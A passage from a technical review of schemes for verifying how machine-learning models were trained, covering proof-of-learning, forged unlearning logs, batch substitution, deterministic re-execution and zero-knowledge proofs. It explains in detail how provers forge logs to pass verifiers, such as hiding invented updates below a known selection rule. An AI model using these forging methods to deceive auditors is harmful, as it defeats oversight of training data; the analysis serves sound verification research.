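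No proof of security followed, but Fang and colleagues proved that, for any distribution of false updates, there is a largest tolerance that keeps the share of accepted false updates below a chosen limit. If that tolerance is too small for enough honest updates to be accepted, no tolerance can meet both requirements. To check this, the verifier would need to know both the distribution of honest noise and the distribution of false updates, which the forger chooses.

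Setting α to 1 therefore has experimental support but no guarantee. It also lets a forger's logged update differ from the re-run by almost its own length and still pass. Fang and colleagues leave open whether a forger could pass the check even under the best possible tolerance.

### How a known selection rule helps the forger

So far we have assumed that the verifier can re-run every update. In practice, proof-of-learning is meant to let the verifier re-run only a few, and Fang and colleagues showed that the rule for choosing them is a separate weakness.

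Re-running the Q largest updates in each epoch can catch a suspiciously large update, but whoever writes the log decides how large each update is. A forger who knows Q can include Q large, genuine updates in every epoch and make all the invented ones smaller. The verifier then re-runs only the genuine updates and finds nothing wrong. In the experiments, with Q set to 5, this happened every time. A verifier who re-ran more than five updates per epoch would have found the invented ones.

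With a checkpoint every 12 steps and Q = 1, the verifier re-runs 3.1% of the claimed training. With Q = 5, it re-runs 15%. A forger who knows the rule needs to do only the training that the verifier will repeat, plus some trivial arithmetic, so checking less also reduces the computation needed to forge a log.

The underlying problem is that the rule considers the size of each update in isolation. A valid update is evidence about the others only if it could not have existed without them. Selecting a representative set would require knowing how the steps of a training run depend on one another, which is an open problem.

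The verifier could keep Q secret. Fang and colleagues criticise Zhang and colleagues for assuming that the forger knows the tolerance δ, and say that the verifier has no reason to reveal such settings. However, the forger in Fang and colleagues' own attack knows both δ and Q. Secrecy seems a poor defence for a regulator that checks many companies, since every company it checks learns something about how the check works.

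Nguyen and colleagues take the more promising approach of drawing updates at random after the prover has committed to the log. If 85% of the updates are invented, which is roughly the share when Q = 5, the chance that ten random re-runs all hit genuine ones is less than one in 100 million. But random selection only helps if the verifier can tell an invented update from a genuine one by re-running it. With a fixed tolerance, the invented updates would also pass, so the verifier needs to change both how it selects updates and how it sets the tolerance.

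### Whether a valid log is cheaper to make afterwards

The logs in Fang and colleagues' attacks are invalid because no real training produced most of their updates. If a verifier could detect every such update, a forger would have to find a real sequence of training steps that ends at the stolen weights. The assumption is that finding one takes at least as much computation, on average, as honest training.

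A forger has to use the stolen weights to steer the training towards them, because training the model again from scratch would end far from them. Independently trained ResNet-20 models end about 71 apart in ℓ2 distance, although their weights have a norm, or distance from zero, of only about 55. For ResNet-50, Fang and colleagues measured a distance of 58 and a norm of 45. In both cases, the models were further from one another than from a model with every weight set to zero.

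Fang and colleagues tried several ways of steering training toward stolen weights. A forger might, for example, order the training examples so that each step moves the model closer to those weights. To test this, they trained a model for one step on a single example, measured whether it had moved closer, and repeated this for every example in the training set. No example moved the model closer, whether it was freshly initialised or had already trained for 200 epochs, on either CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Choosing different batches is unlikely to help, since the gradient of a batch is the average of the gradients of its examples.

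They then tried to create artificial data for the purpose. This set two aims against each other, because the model had to fit the data and also approach the stolen weights, and progress on one often undid progress on the other. The most successful attempt used a modified training algorithm that combined several past updates in whatever proportions led closest to the target. The distance shrank steadily, but after 200 epochs, the length of an honest run, it was still well above zero. (The verifier would not normally accept such an algorithm anyway.)

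There is also a small mathematical result about luck. Some honest runs happen to need less computation than others, so a forger could keep sampling valid logs in the hope of a cheap one. Let E be the average cost of a valid log, and suppose that the forger wants one that costs at most cE, where c is less than 1. By a standard inequality, the chance that a single draw is this cheap is at most:

P = Var / ((1 − c)² · E²)

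Var is the variance of the cost, the square of its standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 1% of the average and the forger wants to halve the cost, P is 0.0004. The forger would then need at least about 2,700 draws for a two-in-three chance of success. This rules out forging by random draws, but it doesn't apply to a forger with a better method.

Fang and colleagues believe that no method currently exists for producing a valid log with little computation, but they warn that experiments can't cover every possible attack and that progress in optimisation might lead to one. The evidence comes from two image-recognition networks and a handful of strategies. Even so, this assumption has held up much better than the other two. Every successful attack described here got an invalid log past the verifier, and none produced a valid log with little computation.

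Even if someone did find a way to forge a log with little computation, a timestamp on the rightful owner's log would still settle a dispute between two parties who claim the same model. A timestamp is less useful to a regulator, who usually has only the log from the company under investigation.

A spoofed log also undermines claims about data. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) points out that if two logs with different training examples both pass for the same finished model, they contradict each other about whether the model was trained on some examples. The verifier can't tell from the check which log is right. A company that trained the model has more ways to exploit this, because it can start from the true log.

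### Later schemes

Some newer schemes verify training without re-running it. *PoLO* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses watermarks, which are patterns of bits hidden in a model's weights that someone with the right key can read. The prover divides the training into stretches. A hash of the weights at the end of each stretch determines the watermark for the next stretch and its position in the weights, and the prover trains until the weights carry at least 99% of that watermark's bits. The verifier takes two successive checkpoints, uses the earlier one to compute which watermark the later one should contain, and accepts if at least 70% of the bits match and the model is accurate enough on a public test set. The verifier never sees the training data. In the experiments, verification took about 1.4% to 20% of the training time.

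To test PoLO, Deng and colleagues tried to replace the owner's watermarks with forged ones. Overwriting selected weights took at most a few minutes but ruined the model's accuracy, which fell from 89% to 48% for one network on CIFAR-10. Retraining all the weights preserved accuracy but always took longer than honest training, up to 4.5 times as long. Deng and colleagues count any attack that takes as long as honest training as a failure. But their figures show that in 4 of 24 settings, this retraining pushed the owner's watermark below the 70% needed for acceptance, taking 1.7 to 2.7 times as long as honest training. A thief willing to spend that much time could leave the owner unable to pass the check on the altered model.

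The more serious limitation is that Deng and colleagues assume the prover may exaggerate the amount of work but doesn't tamper with the training or the watermarking. That assumption makes sense in a marketplace where thieves are the main problem, but it makes the check of little use to a regulator who suspects the provider. The check also involves no training data, so it can't support any claim about which data the provider used.

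Chang, Jiang and colleagues published a proof-of-training scheme for model ownership in 2025. Deng and colleagues argue from its design that it inherits the weaknesses of proof-of-learning, because it still relies on logging and re-running the training. An argument from design is weaker evidence than a successful attack.

Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, kept the re-runs but changed most of the procedure around them. Their scheme is for a customer who pays a provider to train an existing model further. Before the work starts, the customer publishes the starting model, the data, the order of the batches and all the settings. The provider trains the model and commits to its checkpoints before a random draw decides which parts a committee of verifiers will re-run.

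The committee compares gradients instead of weights. At the end of each re-run, its members compute the gradient at their own result and at the logged checkpoint, using the same batch, and look at how the differences are distributed across the entries. The distribution may reveal a large change to a few entries that a single overall distance can hide. The limits on these differences come from honest re-runs on ten kinds of GPU and are tripled as a safety margin. Even without that margin, the check rejected at most 0.43% of honest steps in the main tests.

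Su and colleagues tested OVIG on language, image-recognition and image-generation models. It caught every provider who dropped part of a batch, reused old updates, computed with lower precision or tampered with the data. They also simulated a provider who knew the limits and stayed within them while trying to change the model's answers to selected inputs. This attack never succeeded against OVIG but did succeed against the original proof-of-learning, even with a checkpoint at every step. OVIG added 14.3% to the training computation, not counting the one-off work of setting the limits.

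These results are good, but they come from the designers' own tests, as do those for PoLO. The original proof-of-learning also resisted every attack its designers tried in 2021, but it failed against attacks by outsiders. It is the only scheme discussed here with a documented record of such attacks. OVIG also has stated gaps. It covers only deviations that show up in the gradients, leaves out attacks on the optimiser's internal state, and does not keep the data private during a dispute.

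Fixing the settings in advance stops the provider from logging a learning rate near zero. This suits outsourced training, where the customer designs the job. A company that trains its own model chooses the data and settings, so someone else would have to judge whether its published plan was reasonable.

OVIG checks only part of each run and relies on a deposit to deter the rest of the cheating. The provider forfeits an amount L if caught. Su and colleagues derive how large it must be:

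L > (S + (1 − p) · V) / (p − f) − R

Suppose a training job costs 100 to do honestly and pays 110, and cheating saves the provider 50. The check catches a cheating provider 10% of the time and wrongly fails an honest one 0.5% of the time. If the provider gains nothing else by cheating, a forfeit of about 420 for failing the check is enough to deter it. If successful cheating is worth another 1,000, for instance because it conceals the use of data the provider had no right to use, the forfeit has to be about 9,900, or 99 times the cost of honest training.

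## Why unlearning logs are a harder case

A provider that receives a removal request can start its forgery from a true training history, whereas the forgers who defeated proof-of-learning had to invent most of theirs. If a photo appeared in 20 of 12,000 batches, the provider only has to alter the log at those 20 steps.

Thudi and colleagues begin with the obvious way to prove exact unlearning, which they call proof-of-unlearning. The provider retrains the model without the disputed data and hands over the training log. The verifier re-runs the steps and confirms that none of the batches contain the data. But the case for trusting such logs assumed that the forger was a thief who had only the final weights and would have to fake the whole log. A provider that doesn't want to retrain already has a real log from the old run. It can replace only the batches that contain the disputed data and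 present the result as the log of a new run.

A provider may be tempted to skip retraining for reasons besides saving computation. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, point out that retraining may produce a noticeably different model, and the provider may prefer the one it has. In their example, a model with a single weight starts training close to the dividing line between two solutions. The weight settled at −2 with the original 20 data points, but at 2 when they changed only the first point, from −0.5 to 0.2.

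### Different batches with the same update

Thudi and colleagues define a valid log as a sequence of checkpoints wₜ and batches xₜ in which every step satisfies:

d(wₜ₊₁, g(wₜ, xₜ)) ≤ ε

Here g(wₜ, xₜ) is the result of one training step from wₜ on the batch xₜ, d is a distance and ε is the tolerance. A forging map turns an exact log into another valid log that has the same checkpoints but takes its batches from a different data set. If the second data set is the first with one photo removed, the new log meets every requirement of a proof-of-unlearning, even though the provider has not retrained the model.

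A very small model is enough to show how two batches can produce the same update. It has one weight w and predicts y as w·x. The loss is half the squared error, so the gradient for one example is (w·x − y)·x. Suppose that w is currently 2 and the learning rate is 0.1:

| | First example (x, y) | Gradient | Second example (x, y) | Gradient | Mean gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch A | (1, 1) | 1 | (3, 5) | 3 | 2 |
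| Batch B | (2, 3) | 2 | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 |

Either batch moves the weight from 2 to 2 − 0.1 · 2 = 1.8. If someone asks the provider to remove (3, 5), the provider can replace batch A with batch B in the log, and a verifier who re-runs the step will still get exactly 1.8. The two batches give the same update only at this point in training. At w = 1.8 their mean gradients are 1.0 and 1.5, so the forger needs a new substitute each time the disputed example appears in training.

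In a model with one weight, a forger's substitute batch has to match only one number. In LeNet-5, a small digit-recognition network with about 62,000 weights, it has to come close to the original gradient in every entry. The forger does have some freedom in choosing the substitute, which *zkUnlearner* (2025) notes can even differ in size from the batch it replaces.

### Why large batches help the forger

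Thudi and colleagues prove that substitutes exist if the batches are large enough. The updates from single examples vary a lot, but their average over a large batch is close to the average over all possible data. Two large batches therefore give similar updates even if they have no examples in common.

Call the average update μ, and let σ² be the variance of a single example's update, added up over all the weights. By Chebyshev's inequality, the update from a batch of b examples lies further than ε from μ with probability at most σ²/(bε²). If the original batch and a substitute both land within ε of μ, they are within 2ε of each other. Given a second data set of n batches, the chance that at least one of them will serve as a substitute at a particular step is at least:

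(1 − σ²/(bε²)) · (1 − (σ²/(bε²))ⁿ)

Suppose σ is 0.01 and ε is 0.001, so the verifier accepts errors up to 0.002. With batches of 100, σ²/(bε²) is 1, and the formula gives only a trivial lower bound of zero on the probability. With batches of 10,000, σ²/(bε²) falls to 0.01, and the forger has about a 99% chance at each step. For a photo that appeared 20 times, the chance of replacing every occurrence is about 82%.

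As the batches grow, this chance approaches certainty for any tolerance above zero. Thudi and colleagues conclude that, for some data sets, a log contains no information about which data produced the weights.

The theorem is an existence proof, and the paper acknowledges that it doesn't show what the substitutes look like. A real provider also has limited data and can't keep enlarging its batches. On the other hand, the full theorem is stronger than a forger needs. It covers every log that a data set could produce, which makes the guaranteed probability tiny in practice, but the provider has to forge only the log of its own run.

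### The first forged logs

To test whether forging works in practice, Thudi and colleagues trained LeNet-5 on MNIST, a set of 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits. For each step that used a disputed picture, they drew random batches from the remaining data and kept the batch whose update was closest to the logged update. In 100 trials with batches of 1,000, the error was around 10⁻⁶, not counting hardware noise. Batch size had by far the largest effect on the error, as the theory predicts, while the number of pictures to choose from mattered much less. With a pool of only 1,000 pictures, the error was still below 10⁻⁴, which suggests that a provider could deny having used 59 out of every 60 training pictures if the tolerance were loose enough.

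The search takes computation, because the forger has to compute a gradient for every candidate batch. If the picture comes up once per epoch and the forger tries M candidates each time, forging takes less computation than retraining only if M is smaller than the number of batches in an epoch. A later group used 200 candidates. MNIST has 600 batches of 100 per epoch, so forging one picture would take a third of the computation of retraining. With batches of 1,000 there are only 60 per epoch, so retraining would take less computation than forging. The saving becomes large only with much bigger data sets, which are the ones that companies least want to retrain on.

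### Unlearning as a procedure

Thudi and colleagues draw two conclusions. The first is that resemblance to a retrained model is useless as a definition of approximate unlearning. If a forging map exists, the old model counts as one that training without the data could have produced, so the provider can claim to have unlearned the data without changing any weights.

The second is that a log can't prove exact unlearning, because the same sequence of checkpoints can come from a run with the photo or a run without it. The provider instead has to use a method that removes the data's influence, and give outsiders evidence that it carried out this method. Thudi and colleagues compare this with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that one person's data can barely affect the result of a calculation. That guarantee is a property of the algorithm, so nobody can establish it by looking at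 a result.

Thudi and colleagues also consider some remedies and find none sufficient. If the rules forbid a provider from altering its log, the provider can submit a second log and say it retrained the model. If the rules allow only one training run per model, somebody has to enforce that limit, which seems difficult. Cryptographic or other proofs of computation would establish which data went into a calculation, but the provider could run that calculation on substitute batches. Thudi and colleagues think a complete solution would also have to control where the data come from.

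### Denying that the data was ever used

A provider can use a forged log to deny ever having used the data. Outsiders who suspect that a model learned from their data can run a membership inference test, which estimates from the model's behaviour whether a given example was in the training set. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) shows how a provider could answer such a test with a "proof of repudiation", a log in which training on all the data except the disputed example produces nearly the same model.

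They wanted to do this for any training example, so they let many examples share the same substitutes. With 50,000 training pictures and 200 candidate batches, this reduced the work from 10 million gradient computations per training step to about 6,000. They tested the method on LeNet-5 with MNIST and on two larger networks, with 1.5 and 5.8 million weights, trained on CIFAR-10. By their count, it produced valid proofs for nearly 99% of the MNIST pictures and about 88% of the CIFAR-10 pictures.

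These percentages depend on what counts as valid. Kong and colleagues required that the forged model be close to the original and that five membership tests give the same answers for both. The two models are therefore hard to tell apart from outside, but a verifier with a strict tolerance might still reject the log.

The method fails for unusual examples. Kong and colleagues prove this for logistic regression, a simple model with one weight per input, trained on one example at a time. If an example is treated as a list of numbers, its gradient then points in the same direction as the example itself. If all the other examples lie in a plane and the disputed one lies outside it, no other example can give the same gradient. People whose data look unlike anyone else's are therefore the easiest to expose with a membership test, but a provider will also find it hardest to deny having used their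 data.

Kong and colleagues argue that even a false log can help a provider in court, because showing that the model could have been trained without the disputed example raises a reasonable doubt. But in a civil suit, such as an ordinary copyright case, the claimant normally has to show only that the use was more likely than not. Also, if a provider can produce such a log whether or not it used the example, the log is not evidence either way, and the result of the membership test keeps whatever weight it had before.

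The log also has practical problems. It reveals the rest of the training data to whoever checks it, so Kong and colleagues suggest verifying it through a trusted third party or with cryptography. Anyone who knows how many examples the provider trained on can also reject the log, because it accounts for fewer.

### Honest errors and forging errors

Forging works only if the verifier accepts the small errors it leaves behind. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues, 2023) argues that the verifier should accept no error. Computer arithmetic follows fixed rules at a fixed precision, so a verifier who has the original random seeds, software and hardware should be able to reproduce the logged weights exactly. Any difference therefore suggests that the log was forged.

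Under this rule the forger needs a substitute with an identical gradient. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* gives conditions under which the step at a particular checkpoint is provably unforgeable, and a verifier can check them efficiently. They held at every checkpoint the researchers sampled. In a talk on the work, Baluta presented the test as a way for courts to settle disputes between artists and AI companies over training data.

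The verifier will often not have the original hardware, however. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, therefore asked how large honest errors are and whether forging errors can hide among them. They trained four networks on tables, pictures and text, with between 1,601 and 5.7 million weights, saved a checkpoint at every step, and re-ran each step ten times. At ordinary 32-bit precision, no honest error was larger than about 10⁻⁶. The results for LeNet on MNIST show how much depends on the conditions:

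| How the step was re-run | Largest honest error |
|---|---|
| Same kind of GPU | 10⁻⁸ |
| Different kind of GPU | 10⁻⁷ |
| Same kind of GPU, deterministic mode | 0 |
| Different kind of GPU, deterministic mode | 10⁻⁶ |
| Training partly in 16-bit numbers (float16) | 9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Training partly in 16-bit numbers (bfloat16) | 7 × 10⁻⁵ |

They then forged steps from the same runs, using Thudi and colleagues' method and one from *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024, not the Zhang group that attacked proof-of-learning). The second method replaces each disputed example with the most similar remaining example of the same class. It performed about as well as random search, so the same reply applies.

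When the forger had to replace a whole batch, the errors were at least 10,000 times the largest honest error, or about 100 times with bfloat16. For LeNet this implies an error of roughly 10⁻⁴ or more, well above the 10⁻⁶ that Thudi and colleagues reported, and it isn't clear why the two measurements differ. But even 10⁻⁶ is ten times the honest error between two kinds of GPU in normal operation.

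Replacing a single example in a batch is easier, because the others stay the same and dominate the average. The forging error then ranged from about ten to nearly 100,000 times the honest error, though with bfloat16 and batches of 100 it could be as small as the honest error. It depended mainly on how well the model already handled the disputed example. Once the loss on an example is small, its gradient is small too, and almost any other well-learned example can take its place. Early in training, the gradient is large and a good substitute is hard to find. The forger can't wait until the gradient is small, because the example comes up in every epoch and one bad match is enough to expose the log.

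Suliman and colleagues conclude that an informed verifier can detect the existing attacks, but becoming informed is difficult. A verifier who calibrates the tolerance on one RTX 4090 graphics card might set it at 10⁻⁸ for LeNet, and would then reject an honest provider who had used a Tesla V100 in deterministic mode, where the error can reach 10⁻⁶. If the verifier raised the tolerance to 10⁻⁶, they would accept the honest provider, but also any forgery as good as the ones Thudi and colleagues reported.

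The tolerances in the original work on proof-of-learning were much looser still. Jia and colleagues' error for a single honest step of ResNet-20 comes to about 0.07 before normalisation. Suliman and colleagues put the errors of existing forgeries at around 0.01. The networks differ, so the comparison is rough, but a verifier who used the older figure as the tolerance would probably accept most of these forgeries.

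### Could a better search succeed?

All of these attacks choose substitutes from the provider's remaining data, but a forger could also construct new examples. Suliman and colleagues prove that, for batches of one example in fully connected networks (the simplest kind, in which every unit in a layer receives input from every unit in the previous layer), two different examples never have the same gradient, so a constructed example can't match the original's gradient exactly.

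Larger batches leave more room. If each example consists of d numbers, a batch of b examples gives the forger d·b numbers to adjust. In a network whose first hidden layer has d₁ units, infinitely many altered batches give exactly the same gradient if:

d·b > d₁ · (d + b)

MNIST images have 784 pixels. With a batch size of 32 and 8 hidden units, the left side of the condition is 25,088 and the right side is 6,528, so exact substitutes exist. With a batch size of 100 and 100 hidden units, the left side is 78,400 and the right side is 88,400, so the condition no longer guarantees that exact substitutes exist.

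Suliman and colleagues constructed such a batch for the network with 8 hidden units, with an error of only about 10⁻⁷. But the altered pictures may not be valid images, because the equations allow any numbers as pixel values, while an image file can hold only whole numbers from 0 to 255. A verifier can check this quickly. Nobody knows an efficient way to find solutions that are also valid images, and Suliman and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that it may be computationally infeasible.

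Dixit and colleagues approach the question through volume. They consider all the examples whose gradient lies within ε of the gradient of the disputed one, and work out what share of the space of possible examples they occupy. In linear regression, as in the small model above, the gradient is the prediction error multiplied by the example itself. A substitute therefore has to lie in almost exactly the same direction as the disputed example, within a narrow cone. If an example has d numbers and a label, all of them limited to a region of size R, the share is at most:

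d/(d − 1) · ε/R²

For d = 10, R = 1 and ε = 0.01, this is 1.1%. A sharper bound for small ε shrinks in proportion to εᵈ and gives a share of about 10⁻¹⁹ if the original gradient has length 1.

For a network with one hidden layer, the bounds have the same form, with an extra factor for the number of ways the hidden units can switch on and off. For smooth losses in general, the share shrinks at least as fast as ε^((d − r)/2), where r counts the directions in which the data can change with little effect on the gradient. The limit is strong only if r is well below d.

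Dixit and colleagues conclude from these results that forging is possible but brittle, and that a forger would need strange data that a statistical test could pick out. Nobody will find a substitute by drawing random examples, but the small volume that substitutes occupy doesn't make them hard to construct. Slightly retouched copies of a photo also make up a tiny share of all possible images, and anyone can make one. Dixit and colleagues themselves note that in linear regression a forger can solve the equations for a substitute.

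The proposed statistical test would also miss the attacks that people have carried out, which use only ordinary training data. Kong and colleagues checked how often each example appeared in their forged batches and found the frequencies at least as even as in honest training. Every forgery published so far has either a suspiciously large error or suspicious data, though no theorem rules out a forgery with neither for the networks that companies train.

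Thudi and colleagues prove that if updates change smoothly with the data, any example close enough to the disputed one, such as a retouched copy, can stand in for it within the tolerance. A verifier who searches the log only for the exact file would miss such a copy, so the search has to cover near-duplicates as well.

### What a strict verifier can establish

A verifier who can reproduce single steps almost exactly has a good chance of catching today's forgeries. But the measurements above compare individual steps, so the provider has to save a checkpoint at every step, 100 times as often as in OPEN-1B's released log.

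The verifier also has to find the altered steps. Re-running the largest updates helps little, because the forger doesn't change the size of any logged update. If one of the 600 steps in each epoch is altered, 29 random draws would hit an altered step less than 5% of the time. To reach 95%, the verifier would have to re-run about 1,800 of the 12,000 steps in a 20-epoch run, or 15% of the training.

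If the verifier has a record of the old model, it can use a much simpler check and compare the old weights with the new ones. Jia and colleagues' experiments showed that honest retraining from a new random start ends far away from the old weights, so a supposedly retrained model with the same weights wasn't retrained. Comparing hashes would expose an exact copy, and measuring the distance between the two models would expose a slightly altered one. If the provider committed to its batches during the original run, it also can't later produce a log of that run that omits the photo. Neither check works if the verifier first hears of the model when somebody complains about it.

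The problem is harder when the log is entirely true. The provider could select substitute batches that imitate the old updates and then really train a model on them. Every step would reproduce and the photo would appear nowhere, yet it would have influenced the weights, because the provider used the old run to choose the batches. Thudi and colleagues had this possibility in mind when they warned that proofs of computation are not enough. Dixit and colleagues prove that, for losses with a single minimum and under some further conditions, such a run ends very close to the old model. In deep networks, the small differences between the runs may grow, so the imitation might fail. Preventing the provider from choosing the order of the batches would remove most of this freedom. For instance, the order could be derived from a random number published after the provider has committed to its data.

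Even with all these precautions, a log covers only one run. The provider may have trained another model on the photo and kept it, and the log of the first run would look the same.

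## Proofs that need no trusted hardware

Most forged logs pass because the verifier has to tolerate small rounding differences between chips. Researchers have tried to remove this tolerance in two ways, neither of which requires the verifier to trust a signature from the provider's chips. The trainer can record enough about its rounding for someone else to reproduce the run exactly, or it can prove mathematically that it did the calculation, using whole-number arithmetic in which the order of additions doesn't affect the result.

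### Repeating a run to the last digit

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) considers a client who pays a company to train a model and later suspects the company of adding data or stopping early. The client asks an auditor to train the model again with the same data, settings and random seed. The company passes if the auditor gets identical weights. The approach is "optimistic" because the auditor repeats the training only if a client complains.

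The trainer computes each layer in 64-bit numbers and rounds the results to 32 bits so that the two runs match on different GPUs. The chips' 64-bit results differ only in the last digits, so rounding usually removes the difference. It fails when the two results are on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. For example, if one chip gets 0.12349999 and the other gets 0.12350001, rounding to three decimals gives 0.123 and 0.124, and the runs start to diverge.

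The trainer therefore logs whether it rounded up or down, and the auditor copies the decision. Copying can cause an error when a value is very close to a rounded number. If the trainer gets 0.12300001 and rounds down to 0.123, an auditor who gets 0.12299999 and also rounds down would end up with 0.122. Such values are far from the boundary between rounding up and rounding down, so the trainer logs "ignore" for them and the auditor rounds as usual.

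With this log, the weights matched exactly for every pairing of three kinds of NVIDIA GPU. Srivastava and colleagues tested it on a ResNet-50 with 23 million weights, trained from scratch, and on GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights, trained further on Shakespeare. Rounding and logging made the trainer's run 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and the auditor's 1.3 to 1.7 times. The auditor must also repeat the entire training run, whereas proof-of-learning was meant to require repeating only a few percent of it.

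The rounding log takes about 20 megabytes per step for GPT-2, compared with 2.78 gigabytes for saving the model at every step, as a strict version of proof-of-learning would require. For ResNet-50 it takes 96 megabytes per step, about as much as the weights, or 7.5 terabytes over the run's roughly 78,000 steps. Almost all of the log is unnecessary, because the auditor had to correct only 20 to 25 values per step, but nobody can yet predict which ones.

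The trainer needs to store only the hashes of the checkpoints. It arranges these in a Merkle tree, in which each hash is computed from the two below it, up to a single root. If the auditor's root differs from the trainer's, they compare hashes further down, each time following the branch where the hashes differ, until they reach the first checkpoint that doesn't match. With 78,000 checkpoints, this takes 17 comparisons. A judge without the compute for a full training run can then settle the dispute by repeating the short stretch of training that leads to that checkpoint.

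A substitute batch whose gradient is only close to the original now fails. The trainer can still choose how to round wherever the auditor's result lies near a rounding boundary, so with n such places it can pick from 2ⁿ slightly different models. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this isn't enough to plant a chosen flaw, because all these models come from the agreed data and settings and differ less than models trained on the same data in a different order. They leave a full analysis to future work.

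The main drawback is that the auditor must be given all the training data and, if the job was to adapt an existing model, that model's weights as well. A company with a secret model would accept only auditors it trusts, while the client needs at least one auditor who is honest.

GPT-2 is also very small by current standards. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a June 2026 proposal by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, provides some evidence from a larger model. Making training repeatable on eight identical GPUs slowed the training of a language model with 7 billion weights by 1.6% to 8.2%. Matching different kinds of chip is harder. Repeatability on identical GPUs also becomes harder when developers split each layer's calculations across several GPUs, because the available deterministic settings then reduce the bandwidth between them by 64% to 89%.

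### Committing to the data before training

Exact re-execution can't expose a provider that chose its batches in advance to imitate an older run. To limit that freedom, the provider can commit to its inputs before training starts. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that it publish:

h = H( H(specification) ∥ root(data) ∥ root(W₀) )

H is a hash function, the double bars join strings, W₀ is the starting weights, and each root is the top of a Merkle tree. The specification describes the model's architecture and training procedure. The provider can later show that a batch belongs to the committed data by revealing only the hashes on the path from that batch to the root. For a data set of a billion examples, the path for one example has about 30 hashes.

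A provider could still commit to one data set and train on another. In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed checking for this by looking for traces of the data in the checkpoints. Models temporarily overfit the data they train on, so for a while they do better on those examples than on similar ones they haven't just seen. A verifier with the data and the checkpoints can test for this effect. If the log lists a batch that the model never saw, the checkpoint saved after that entry should do no better on that batch than on others.

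According to Srivastava and colleagues, this procedure withstands several known attacks on proof-of-learning. It might do so because checkpoints that a forger places on a straight line between two models would have no particular tendency to fit one batch better than another. But Srivastava and colleagues object that the procedure works only for supervised learning, where every example comes with a correct answer, and that the temporary overfitting may not always occur.

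The test is also better suited to checking that a developer used certain data than that it did not, because the verifier can only test examples that somebody has supplied. A copyright holder could supply a book for testing, but the verifier cannot test for a book that nobody suspects was used.

Another difficulty is that the trainer writes all the commitments. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that it could invent a consistent set for a training run that never happened. They propose an auditor-owned device that records and hashes the traffic on the cables between the provider's machines. This avoids enclaves but still requires trusted equipment in the provider's building. Their fallback, a network card that signs what it observed, is also trusted hardware.

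### Turning a training step into equations

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. For a training step, the statement is that the new weights follow from the committed old weights and the committed data. The one-weight model from the forging example, which predicts w·x, is enough to show how this works. Suppose again that w is 2, the learning rate is 0.1 and the example is x = 3 with the correct answer y = 5. The step consists of four equations:

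| Quantity | Equation | With the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | p = w·x | 6 = 2·3 |
| Error | e = p − y | 1 = 6 − 5 |
| Gradient | g = e·x | 3 = 1·3 |
| New weight w′ | 10·w′ = 10·w − g | 17 = 20 − 3 |

The last equation is multiplied by ten so that every number in it is whole. Real systems do much the same, storing each value as a whole number on a fixed scale and calculating with remainders modulo a very large prime. The proof then proceeds in these steps:

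1. The prover publishes commitments to the data and the old and new weights.
2. It works through the training step and records every intermediate value, such as p, e and g.
3. It commits to this record in the form of polynomials, built so that a particular identity between them holds only if all the equations do.
4. A random point is drawn after the commitments are fixed, and the prover reveals the polynomials' values there, with proof that they match the commitments.
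5. The verifier checks the identity at that point.

One check is enough because two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If d is a million and there are about 10⁷⁷ points to draw from, a prover with a single wrong entry has less than one chance in 10⁷⁰ of escaping detection. This makes the check much more reliable than re-running a sample of the log, which usually misses one altered step among thousands. The prover also mixes random numbers into the polynomials so that the revealed values don't give away the data.

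Neural networks also use functions, such as exponentials, that are hard to express with additions and multiplications. The prover handles these by showing that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

A valid proof shows that the prover knows a data set and a model that match the commitments, and that the model is the result of running the stated algorithm on that data. The verifier learns nothing else about the data or the model. *ZKBoost* (2026), which applies the method to a popular kind of decision-tree model, states this guarantee explicitly.

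The proof therefore needs no tolerance, but it covers a fixed-point version of the calculation, whereas GPUs normally train with floating-point numbers, whose scale varies from one value to the next. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this difference acceptable for proving a model's answers but not its training. Since small rounding differences can grow over a run, a provider would probably have to train in the proof's fixed-point arithmetic from the start.

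A valid proof can also certify a biased model. In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) point out that a prover who picks the random seed can steer the result while running the algorithm correctly. The seed needs to come from a source the prover doesn't control.

### What the proofs cost

Proofs about training are substantially harder than proofs about a model's answers. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) gives three reasons: training runs for a long time, often involves randomness, and carries its state from step to step.

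The most quoted figure is that a proof takes 518 to 4,200 times as long as the training. This figure is for logistic regression and comes from experiments that Garg, Goel and colleagues published in 2023. In *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) use it to argue for trusted hardware.

Measurements of that system also depend on which steps are counted. Srivastava and colleagues report 72 seconds for training and proving on 262,144 examples, which they note excludes a preparatory phase. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, ran the published code on their own machine and report 10 minutes for the proof, plus just over an hour for the commitments. The proof takes up 350 megabytes. Liang, Guo and colleagues also tried exact re-execution of the task that Srivastava and colleagues describe, which took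 7 seconds, including the audit, and 106 kilobytes.

Some systems have a smaller overhead. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) cites VeriML, which took 16.7 seconds to prove a 1.5-second calculation for a small network that reads handwritten digits. But checking the proof took 1.2 seconds, so the verifier saved little time over doing the calculation.

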